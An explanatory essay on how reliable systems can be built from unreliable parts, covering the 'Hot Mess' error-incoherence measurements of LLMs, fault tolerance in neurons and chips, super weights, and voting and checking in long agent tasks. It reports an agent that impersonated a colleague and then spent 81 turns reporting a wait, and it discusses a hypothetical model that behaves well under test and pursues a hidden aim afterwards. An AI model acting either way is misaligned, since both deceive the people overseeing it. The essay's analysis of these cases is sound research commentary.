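Opinions about coherence are a poor substitute for measurements, so Sohl-Dickstein later joined Hägele and others in a project run through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias and variance, as with the kitchen scale. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share that comes from variance:

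error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers twice.

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11, 13 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9, 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first and third models have the same total error, but one makes the same mistake twice and the other errs in opposite directions. The last model has a quarter of the third's error but the same score, because the measure depends only on the kind of error, not its size. Hägele and colleagues scored a set of questions by dividing the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

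The error-incoherence score is the share of a single try's error that averaging many independent tries could remove, so a sceptic who thinks redundancy is useless for learned systems should expect low scores.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing real software faults (SWE-bench), and the questions about AI safety. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. In the multiple-choice tests, the examples shown before the question also varied, so the variance includes their effect as well as that of the random draws.

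For multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models for the probability that each option was correct. They used a version of the formula designed for probabilities, in which bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the truth and variance measures how far individual answers are from the typical one. Two other versions gave similar results.

In SWE-bench, software tests determine whether the model's repair works. Suppose one test passes on a share p of the runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is p and the target is 1. The squared bias is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to 1 − p. The error-incoherence for that test is therefore p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is p. For a failure picked at random, the score is roughly the chance that another run would pass the same test.

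### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote on average, or by how many actions it took in SWE-bench. Their clearest result was that the models' errors were more incoherent in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. The size of the effect differed between models. In SWE-bench, for example, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less.

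A commenter on the paper thought this was trivial, since models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But mistakes can become more common without becoming more varied. For a single software test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls when the test passes less often. On longer tasks, both the total error and the incoherent share of it rose, so the failures must have become less repeatable as well as more common.

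The effect of model size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, using the length of the largest model's reasoning to estimate how hard each question was. Larger models were more accurate at every difficulty level, and their remaining errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

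The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function here was a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. Each network learned from 20,000 paths that an ordinary optimiser had taken, then took 2,048 steps of its own from a new starting point. Larger networks ended nearer the lowest point. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so most of the remaining error was variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

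In this experiment the networks always chose their most probable output, so the variance came from the 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same task. Rerunning a network from the same point would produce the same path and error. The result may still show how errors build up over many steps, but it is weaker evidence about what repetition could repair.

Hägele and colleagues tested that directly with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each account for half of a single answer's error, averaging 32 answers removes about 48% of the total and reduces error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03, but no amount of averaging removes the half due to bias.

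This experiment supports part of the fourth view and contradicts another part. As the sceptics say, averaging did not reduce the systematic errors. But if errors on long tasks come mostly from variance, redundancy could in principle remove most of them, so the hot mess findings are partly encouraging for anyone who hopes to build reliable systems from language models. However, an agent often can't undo its actions, such as deleting a database, whereas thirty-two answers to an exam question can be averaged before anyone acts on them. Variance also tends to accumulate over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it along the way.

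Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a smaller effect. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning lets models detect and correct their own errors. They counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning as a sign of this, but found no clear pattern.

### Disputes about the measure

Critics objected most to the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Such a model is rarely wrong, but it counts as almost completely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

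The measure also differs from coherence in the sense of choices that fit together. A person with circular preferences can make the same choices on every try, and any error is then entirely bias. Variation is not always a fault either, because the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, as a commenter under RobertM's post noted. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always made the same choice would be easier to predict and beat.

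One of the paper's authors replied there that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description of what they had studied. The team then changed the wording. *The Hot Mess of AI* says in its abstract for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. The revised paper says instead that their failures become more incoherent, and it calls the measure "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of an accompanying blog post, calling them sloppy, and said that the new version made clear that the measure concerns the make-up of errors, not their number.

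Not everyone accepts the new name. Tech Policy Press's *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* accepts that outputs vary more on complex tasks but denies that high variance amounts to incoherence, and warns against basing regulation on that inference. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* argues that the score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. An engineer would need to know why the tries differ before deciding how to combine them, but averaging still reduces independent random errors, whatever their cause.

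RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about how size affects error-incoherence. RobertM pointed out that it stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that for Gemma 3 it fell on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein replied that it rose strongly in two of the paper's three main settings, but those were the 2023 survey and the small networks trained to imitate an optimiser. In the language models, it rose mainly on the hardest questions. The evidence supports Sohl-Dickstein's more modest statement that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent, but it would equally support the statement that greater intelligence does not consistently make them more incoherent.

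RobertM accepted that the paper had a real result about reasoning length, but the cause of that result is uncertain. Models write more when a question is hard, so their answers might vary because of the question's difficulty rather than the length of the reasoning. To separate the two, Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

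This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the question itself could still be responsible. Suppose a familiar formula leads quickly to one wrong answer, while the other wrong answers take long calculations to reach. Short attempts will then tend to make the same mistake and long attempts will tend to make different ones, even if length itself has no effect. A better test would vary only the length of the reasoning. Changing the reasoning budget comes closest to this, and when it was changed, more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

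Hägele and colleagues' most contentious claim was a forecast that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They kept it when they revised the paper. They add that their finding makes it relatively more important to study badly specified training goals. Sohl-Dickstein defends extrapolating from present models by arguing that measured trends in AI have often continued from small systems to large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

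RobertM objected that the paper overlooks a model that hides its aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would count as bias. That follows from the definition, but the experimenters can measure only the behaviour they see. If a model gave the right answers during the tests and pursued its own aim afterwards, that aim would add nothing to the bias they recorded, and any small errors it made during the tests could all be variance.

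## Does the result for circuits hold for neurons and neural networks?

Von Neumann applied his theory to brains as well as machines, but it fit brains poorly. In *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled that von Neumann was "unhappy with his findings" because acceptable reliability required better neurons than real brains seem to have, and far too many of them. McCulloch was looking back about ten years, and von Neumann was less pessimistic in the lectures, where he considered bundles of 28,000 lines reasonable for parts as small as neurons. But the quality of neurons is a serious problem, because von Neumann's bundles stop working if components fail more than 1.07% of the time, and a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, may fail about half the time.

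McCulloch blamed part of the trouble on von Neumann's choice of neurons with only two inputs. If each neuron errs once in 200 operations, that design needs 5,000 neurons in each rank, or layer, to limit a bundle to about one error in a million operations. Leo Verbeek connected every line in the input bundles to every computing neuron and got the same reliability from ten neurons per rank. But all ten still compute the same thing, which McCulloch compared to repeating a message over a noisy telephone line when a good code would get it through with less repetition.

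Even a fault that affects every neuron at once can be harmless. Von Neumann repeatedly asked how people can still think and speak after drinking enough alcohol to change the firing threshold of every neuron. In *Three of von Neumann's Biological Questions*, McCulloch, Gesteland and colleagues designed small networks in which such shifts cancel out, much as two kitchen scales that both read 20 grams too heavy still show which of two bags weighs more. But these networks don't become more reliable from one layer to the next when neurons misfire at random regardless of their inputs, which is the case von Neumann studied.

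### Noise that can take any value

The neurons in these designs either fire or stay silent. Signals in artificial neural networks and the firing rates of biological neurons can vary continuously. A gate can restore a slightly disturbed voltage to 0 or 1, but a neuron that receives 0.63 instead of 0.6 can't make the same correction, because 0.63 might have been the right value.

Repetition is much less effective against noise in continuous values than against errors in digital signals. If a digital signal is wrong 10% of the time, a faultless majority vote among nine independent copies is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, and a vote among 25 copies is wrong about once in six million. But averaging N independent copies of a noisy continuous value reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so cutting it to a thousandth takes a million copies.

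Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, studied neurons with both kinds of fault. Each synapse fails with probability p, and each neuron's output picks up random noise with standard deviation σ. Repetition can handle the failures when there is no noise. If a failed neuron outputs 0, three copies of a signal might read 5, 5 and 0, and their median is still 5. The neurons that compute the median can be faulty too, and in simulations this scheme worked when p was below about 3.7%. But it doesn't meet the paper's standard of fault tolerance when σ is above zero, because the number of copies needed grows too fast as the permitted error shrinks.

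### A code borrowed from grid cells

Zlokapa and colleagues turned to grid cells for a better code. These neurons, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, help represent an animal's location. As a rat crosses a room, a grid cell fires at many points that form a regular hexagonal pattern. You can't tell from one cell's firing which point the rat has reached, but groups of cells whose patterns have different spacings can together identify the place.

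The same idea works for numbers. Choose M periods λ₁, λ₂, … with no common factors, and represent a number x by its phases, meaning how far through each period it falls:

φ_j = x/λ_j, keeping only the part after the decimal point.

With periods of 3, 5 and 7, the number 17 has phases of 0.67, 0.40 and 0.43, and every whole number from 0 to 104 has a different set. To decode a set of phases, the network gives each candidate number x the score

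cos(2π(x/λ₁ − φ₁)) + cos(2π(x/λ₂ − φ₂)) + …

and picks the highest. A phase that agrees perfectly with the candidate adds 1, and one that is half a cycle out subtracts 1. Without noise, 17 scores 3, and its closest rivals, 2 and 32, score 2.62. A fourth period of 11 raises the score of 17 to 4, while its closest rival, now 38, gets only 3.15.

More periods make the right answer easier to distinguish, because its score grows in proportion to the number of periods, M, while the noise in the scores grows only with √M. The number of periods needed grows with the logarithm of the required reliability, so reducing decoding errors from one in a thousand to one in a million roughly doubles the number needed.

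The decoder can output only numbers from a fixed list, so it removes any noise too small to change its output, just as a gate does when it restores a voltage to 0 or 1. The code therefore doesn't preserve arbitrary continuous values. Its advantage over repetition is that a few noisy phases can distinguish a great many numbers.

If the decoder were faultless, this would only be error correction. Zlokapa and colleagues assumed noise in every neuron, including those that decode. Their basic unit is a group of faulty neurons that together do the work of one reliable neuron, in three steps:

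1. It adds the incoming phases, which adds the numbers they represent. For the period of 5, 17 has a phase of 0.4 and 20 has a phase of 0, and their sum, 0.4, is the phase of 37.
2. It decodes the result, which removes the noise that has built up.
3. It encodes the output as new phases. To compute AND, for example, it adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, then sends the phases for 1 if the sum is 2 and the phases for 0 otherwise.

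Encoding adds fresh noise, but the next unit removes it before it can accumulate. McCulloch had described an earlier scheme by Cowan and Winograd in which every rank of neurons likewise decodes, computes and encodes. No neuron in that scheme has a fixed job. McCulloch thought asking what a single neuron in the frontal cortex does might be like asking what the third letter of English words does.

Zlokapa and colleagues dealt with failed synapses by building NAND gates from these units and arranging them in Evans and Pippenger's design, which works as long as each gate errs less than 8.9% of the time. They proved that if σ and p are below certain thresholds, faulty neurons can simulate any formula of N perfect gates with a total error of at most ε. This takes on the order of N log(N/ε) neurons, so the redundancy grows slowly, as it does for circuits.

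They then compared the thresholds with biology. Grid cells have roughly ten spacings, or periods, and the brain repeats each pattern in thousands of cells. With 10 periods and 3,000 copies of each, the network could tolerate σ of about 1.4 and p of about 0.7, for signals between 0 and 1. Biological values are about 0.5 for both. With only one copy of each period, the network would tolerate far less noise, because averaging 3,000 copies cuts the noise by a factor of about 55.

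This result answers, at least in theory, the objection that real neurons are not good enough to compute reliably. It shows that a code like the one in the entorhinal cortex is sufficient for reliable computation, but not that the cortex computes this way. Biologists have found grid codes that store information such as location, whereas Zlokapa and colleagues altered the code to carry out logic. They also assumed that each neuron's noise is independent of the others' and that the connections have exactly the right strengths. They acknowledge that only experiments could show whether brains compute fault-tolerantly.

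### Trained networks on faulty chips

Zlokapa and colleagues designed their network to tolerate faults, but engineers usually train networks assuming that the chips work. In *CodeNet*, Dutta, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while deliberately corrupting some of the calculations. An error probability of 0.0003 per machine at each major step ruined ordinary training.

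They remedied this by spreading coded copies of the calculations over 38 machines, which reached 89% accuracy in 39 minutes. For comparison, 40 machines did every calculation twice and went back to a saved state whenever the two results differed. They took almost four hours to reach the same accuracy. The coded method tolerates errors even in the steps that detect errors, but a few very short verification steps must be free of errors.

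A trained network tolerates faults better. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters on 13 tasks, including yes-or-no questions, mathematics and programming. It ran every question ten times, each time flipping a single bit in either a stored parameter or an intermediate result. The software always picked the most probable token, so any change in the answer came from the fault.

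Most of these faults did little harm. On yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was right 84.0% of the time without faults. A faulty intermediate result lowered this to 82.7% if it occurred while the model was reading the question, and to 79.4% if it occurred during the first token of the answer. Later faults had no effect because the first token already contained the answer. On programming tasks, the three models' average score fell most, from 42.4% to 37.4%, after a flip in a stored parameter. Such a flip affects every later token, whereas a wrong intermediate result may disappear after one step.

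The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. The models stored each number in 16 bits, some setting its size and others its finer digits. Flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, but flipping the highest size bit gives 32,768. When Huang and colleagues flipped that highest size bit in Phi, its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions fell to 62.8%, while flips in other positions left it above 80%.

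The harm also depended on where the fault occurred. Faults in the last three or four layers did the most harm, though only by a point or two in the researchers' example, because later layers often dilute or correct errors from earlier ones. An error spreads out when an operation expands the signal into more numbers and becomes concentrated when one compresses it into fewer. In one mathematics problem, faults at most points in the answer had no effect, but faults at two points reduced accuracy by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such points are tokens that the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a later calculation.

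This is much weaker tolerance than von Neumann's. His theorem covers components that all fail at a constant rate, whereas these models were tested with one flipped bit. A model with 3.8 billion parameters performs at least a few billion multiplications per token. If 0.5% of them failed, as in von Neumann's example, each token would involve about 19 million faults.

Knowing where a model is fragile reduces the computation needed to protect it. Huang and colleagues had models generate the first token twice and start again if the two copies differed. This caught 82% of the harmful faults that occurred before or during the first token, and users waited only 3.4% longer for that token. They also used checksums, which compare the sum of a calculation's outputs with the value it should have. Checking only the most vulnerable calculations, about 31% of the total, prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy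 loss.

### Weights a model can't lose

A random fault is unlikely to hit any particular parameter, so results averaged over many random faults can hide extreme weaknesses. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single parameter of Meta's Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and it wrote gibberish. When they kept that parameter and removed the 7,000 largest other parameters, accuracy fell only to 69%.

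The researchers call such a parameter a super weight, and found between one and six in each model they listed. It produces one enormous value in an early layer, which the network carries almost unchanged to later layers. One of its effects is to lower the probability of very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous value without the super weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also work in other ways.

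Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the parameters that Yu and colleagues had identified, though the damage varied. On a four-option multiple-choice science test, the smaller of two OLMo models fell from 61% to 27% accuracy, close to guessing, while the larger fell from 73% to 61%.

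Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest parameters from five other models without harming them, and conclude that super weights are not universal. But Yu and colleagues had looked for parameters that produce enormous values, and noted that a super weight need not be the largest parameter. The test therefore shows that size is a poor guide to importance, but doesn't establish whether the five models have super weights.

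Models made of many smaller networks, called experts, have a similar weakness. Only a few experts work on each token, and Huang and colleagues found that this makes the models less sensitive to random memory faults, because many faults land in idle experts. But according to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of the 6,144 experts in one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models makes it produce repetitive, uninformative text.

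Training therefore produces some fault tolerance as a side effect, but not dependably. In von Neumann's bundles, no single line matters much because the designer spread every signal over thousands of them. Ordinary training rewards good predictions on working hardware and doesn't penalise a network for relying on one parameter. A backup may still be possible. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reports deleting a super weight from the smaller OLMo model and then training a small patch to a single row of parameters, which recovered about 93% of the lost performance. The patch compensated for the missing weight without restoring it, so the network had room for a backup that its original training had not supplied.

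### When noise favours inconsistent choices

Noise inside a brain also affects how it should choose. Suppose an employer compares three job candidates on three equally important qualities.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Motivation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Each candidate's scores add up to 15, so a consistent employer would be indifferent. But suppose that when comparing any two candidates, the employer halves the lower score on each quality. Between A and B, A gets 0.5 + 5 + 9 = 14.5 and B gets 9 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 12, so A wins. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A. The employer's preferences are circular, like those of the victim of a money pump.

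People seem to choose roughly this way. *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments with 93 people, who watched pairs of bars appear on a screen and tried to choose the side with the higher average. When the averages were equal but one side had the higher bar more often, people in the first experiment chose that side 61% to 63% of the time. Slowing the display from 0.4 seconds per pair to one second didn't remove the effect, so haste was not the only cause.

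In the fourth experiment, the bars stood for job candidates' scores, and 11 of the 21 people made significantly circular choices. Only three did so by a stricter statistical test, which the researchers considered too conservative for their task.

Discounting the lower score throws away information, but it can still improve accuracy. Suppose one candidate scores 6, 7 and 8 and another scores 5, 6 and 7. The totals are 21 and 18, a lead of 3. If the employer halves the lower score in each pair, the totals are 21 and 9, a lead of 12. If noise in the brain then adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 to the difference between the totals, the employer picks the better candidate 73% of the time with the full scores and 99% of the time with the lower scores halved.

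The method can choose the candidate with the lower total, because it favours candidates who win often over those who win by a lot. If one candidate scores 8, 4 and 4 and another scores 5 on everything, the first has the higher total, 16 to 15, but halving the lower score in each comparison puts the second ahead, 12.5 to 12. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, counting every score in full was best when the running totals had no noise. As noise in the totals increased, the most accurate strategy was to discount the lower scores more heavily. More noise in the scores themselves had the opposite effect, because winning a comparison was then a weaker sign of which option was better.

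The researchers also estimated the noise in each person's totals and found that people with more noise discounted more heavily, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81 across the four experiments. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar pattern in a different choice task. We would expect this pattern if people adapt to their own noise, but a correlation can't establish that the noise causes the discounting.

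If such an adaptation exists, inconsistent choices can be a sensible response to noisy parts, but not always the best one. Multiplying every score by four would also have turned the lead of 3 into a lead of 12, without making the choices circular. Tsetsos and colleagues accept that a large enough boost to both options might work better than discounting one, but assume that limits on energy and computation prevent the brain from doing this. Their case for intransitive choice therefore applies only to a decision-maker that can't make its signals strong enough to overcome the noise.

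## Can voting and checking keep long tasks free of errors?

Averaging several answers to an exam question removes much of the random error, but an agent, a program in which a language model takes one action after another, may make hundreds of decisions that build on earlier ones. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, all n steps succeed with probability

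p^n.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.99, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. A 1,000-step task succeeds about once in 23,000 tries.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this argument to language models by treating each token as a step. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he reasoned that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying within it falls exponentially with length. He recommended abandoning models that generate text one token at a time, although he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

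### How real errors differ from the formula

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no repairs. The result is very different if errors can be repaired. Suppose a model on the right track leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step, and a model off the track returns with probability 0.1. Over many steps, the probability of being on the right track settles at 0.1/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 91%, and doesn't fall further as the task gets longer.

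Errors also aren't spread evenly. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant parts of the text, and argues that most of the serious risk lies in these key tokens. But concentrating errors in fewer tokens doesn't by itself make a long text more likely to be free of them. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 1% error rate, all of them are right with probability 0.00004. If 100 key tokens have a 10% error rate and the others never fail, the average error rate is the same but the probability is slightly lower, at 0.00003. The odds for long texts improve only if a text twice as long contains fewer than twice as many key tokens. The paper assumes that it does, but acknowledges that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and their error rates together on one benchmark.

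There is better evidence on how often agents recover from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. After their first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. Agents fixing software often didn't notice their mistakes but recovered because feedback from the environment revealed them. Agents operating computers noticed more of their mistakes but got less feedback, and tended to stay stuck. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, later repaired only 19% of its wrong steps.

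The errors are also not independent. Rahman and colleagues found that a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Clustering can make a perfect run more likely. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong on average, but the errors come in bursts of ten. A burst then starts about once in 1,000 steps, so about 90% of 100-step runs contain no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent, while the remaining runs go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a similar pattern, in which runs either go well or derail. It describes independent compounding as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law.

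Failed runs often contain information that could have corrected the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the paper's opening example, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

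The formula p^n therefore describes many real agents poorly, but they still don't repair enough of their own errors to be dependable over long tasks. Engineers can instead build error repair into the program that calls the model.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may be moved at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 63 for six disks and 1,048,575 for twenty. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but failed almost every time as the number grew.

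Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate set of model calls:

1. The program sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with one move and the position that results.
2. The program discards the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
3. It counts identical replies as votes and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
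4. It makes the winning move and starts again from the new position, without passing on any of the earlier reasoning.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. For any sequence of votes that gives the right answer a lead of k, there is a mirror image that gives the wrong answer the same lead. The two sequences differ only in that k right votes have become wrong ones, so the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

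1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.99, the results are as follows.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

Raising the lead by one vote makes a wrong step about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as does the size of von Neumann's bundles. A lead of four requires about 4.1 valid replies per step on average, or 4.3 million for the whole puzzle.

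MAKER uses an ordinary computer program to count the votes, and the program's error rate is negligible compared with the model's. Von Neumann's machines had no such reliable component to correct their errors.

Voting on one move at a time also costs much less than voting on long sequences of moves. At p = 0.99, a call that makes 100 moves gets them all right 37% of the time, and a call that makes 1,000 moves does so about once in 23,000 tries. The program would need an enormous number of replies before several agreed on the right 1,000-move sequence. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call.

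To choose a model for the full puzzle, the researchers tested several on random samples of steps and estimated which would cost the least for a 95% chance of a perfect run. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't a reasoning model. It made few enough errors that a lead of three votes was sufficient. MAKER then solved the 20-disk puzzle, making more than a million moves without an error.

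Discarding suspicious replies mattered mainly at unusually difficult steps. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but without the discards, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent.

One step still took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the wrong replies printed in the paper treated the bottom disk of one list, number 14, as the top one. They therefore put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was actually number 2. The replies put disk 13 in different positions in the new list, so MAKER counted them as two different answers. If the positions had matched, all these votes would have gone to the same wrong answer.

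Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They instructed the model to move the smallest disk clockwise by one peg if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with a different disk. Anyone who follows these rules will solve the puzzle, and a short program can do so without a language model. The researchers acknowledge this and say that they were testing execution rather than insight. Their result shows that voting can keep a very long procedure free of errors, but not that a model can find the procedure.

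They made a small start on that problem with multiplication. Some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit problem in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. These tasks are much shorter than the puzzle, and people have known for centuries how to divide them into steps.

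### What voting and checking cost

Voting can only compare answers, whereas a verifier accepts or rejects a single answer and can use far fewer resources over a long task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates the difference using a mathematical model called the Language Model Agent Machine, which treats the language model's abilities as fixed and counts the calls, memory and checks the surrounding program uses.

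To find the cost of voting, they imagined a path that forks at every step. At each fork, the model picks the right branch with probability 1/2 + γ/2, so its lead over the wrong branch is γ. After a wrong turn, the later forks look exactly like those on the right path, so nothing reveals the mistake. Zhao and colleagues proved that, to keep the chance of failure over n forks below δ, any method that settles each fork by repeated calls before moving on needs an average of at least

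n/(4γ²) × ln(n/(8δ))

calls. The logarithm appears because a longer path needs safer decisions, just as a larger circuit needed bigger bundles.

If a model is right 60% of the time (γ = 0.2) and we allow a 10% chance of failure over 1,000 forks, the bound is about 44,600 calls, or about 45 per fork. MAKER's voting rule would use about 115,000 calls. On a path of a million forks, the bound rises to 88 calls per fork.

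A perfect verifier removes the logarithm. The program asks for an answer, checks it, and tries again if the verifier rejects it. No wrong answer ever gets through, so a longer task doesn't require safer steps. If the model errs with probability ε, each step takes an average of 1/(1 − ε) attempts, and if a check costs c times as much as a model call, the total cost is

n(1 + c)/(1 − ε).

In the example, 1,000 forks take about 1,667 model calls and the same number of checks. The number of calls and checks per fork stays the same for a million forks.

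An imperfect verifier can let errors through again. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. The program can check each answer several times and keep it only if it passes every check. If the checks err independently, Zhao and colleagues' formulas give these results.

| Checks per answer | Accepted answers that are wrong | Attempts per step | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right |
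|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55% | 1.10 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.058% | 1.17 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 1.23 | 94% |

The number of checks now has to grow with the logarithm of the task's length. The model also has to make more attempts, because every extra check rejects 5% of the right answers that reach it.

Repeated checks are less useful if the verifier makes the same mistake each time it judges the same answer. Suppose it accepts the same 10% of wrong answers every time. Three checks then accept as many wrong answers as one check but reject more right ones, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.55% to 0.61%. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this problem in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy as a verifier depended on the answer it was judging.

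### Going back to a checkpoint

Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. Each step multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. The model made an error in 4.9% of steps, so the compounding formula predicts that a chain will succeed with probability 0.951^16, or 0.448. Of 100 chains, 51 succeeded, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The formula worked well here because the task closely matches LeCun's assumptions, in that a wrong number carries over into every later step and nothing in the task reveals the error.

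One remedy is to check the result every k steps and, if it is wrong, return to the last accepted result and redo the whole segment. A segment succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it takes an average of (1 − ε)^−k attempts. Each attempt costs k model calls plus one check, and there are n/k segments, so the total cost is

T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^−k.

Checking every 4 steps divides the task into four segments. If a check counts as one model call, each attempt at a segment takes 5 calls. Each segment takes an average of 1.222 attempts, so the forecast total is 4 × 5 × 1.222 = 24.4 calls. Other intervals take more calls.

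| Steps between checks | Forecast cost of 16 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 26.9 |
| 16 | 37.9 |

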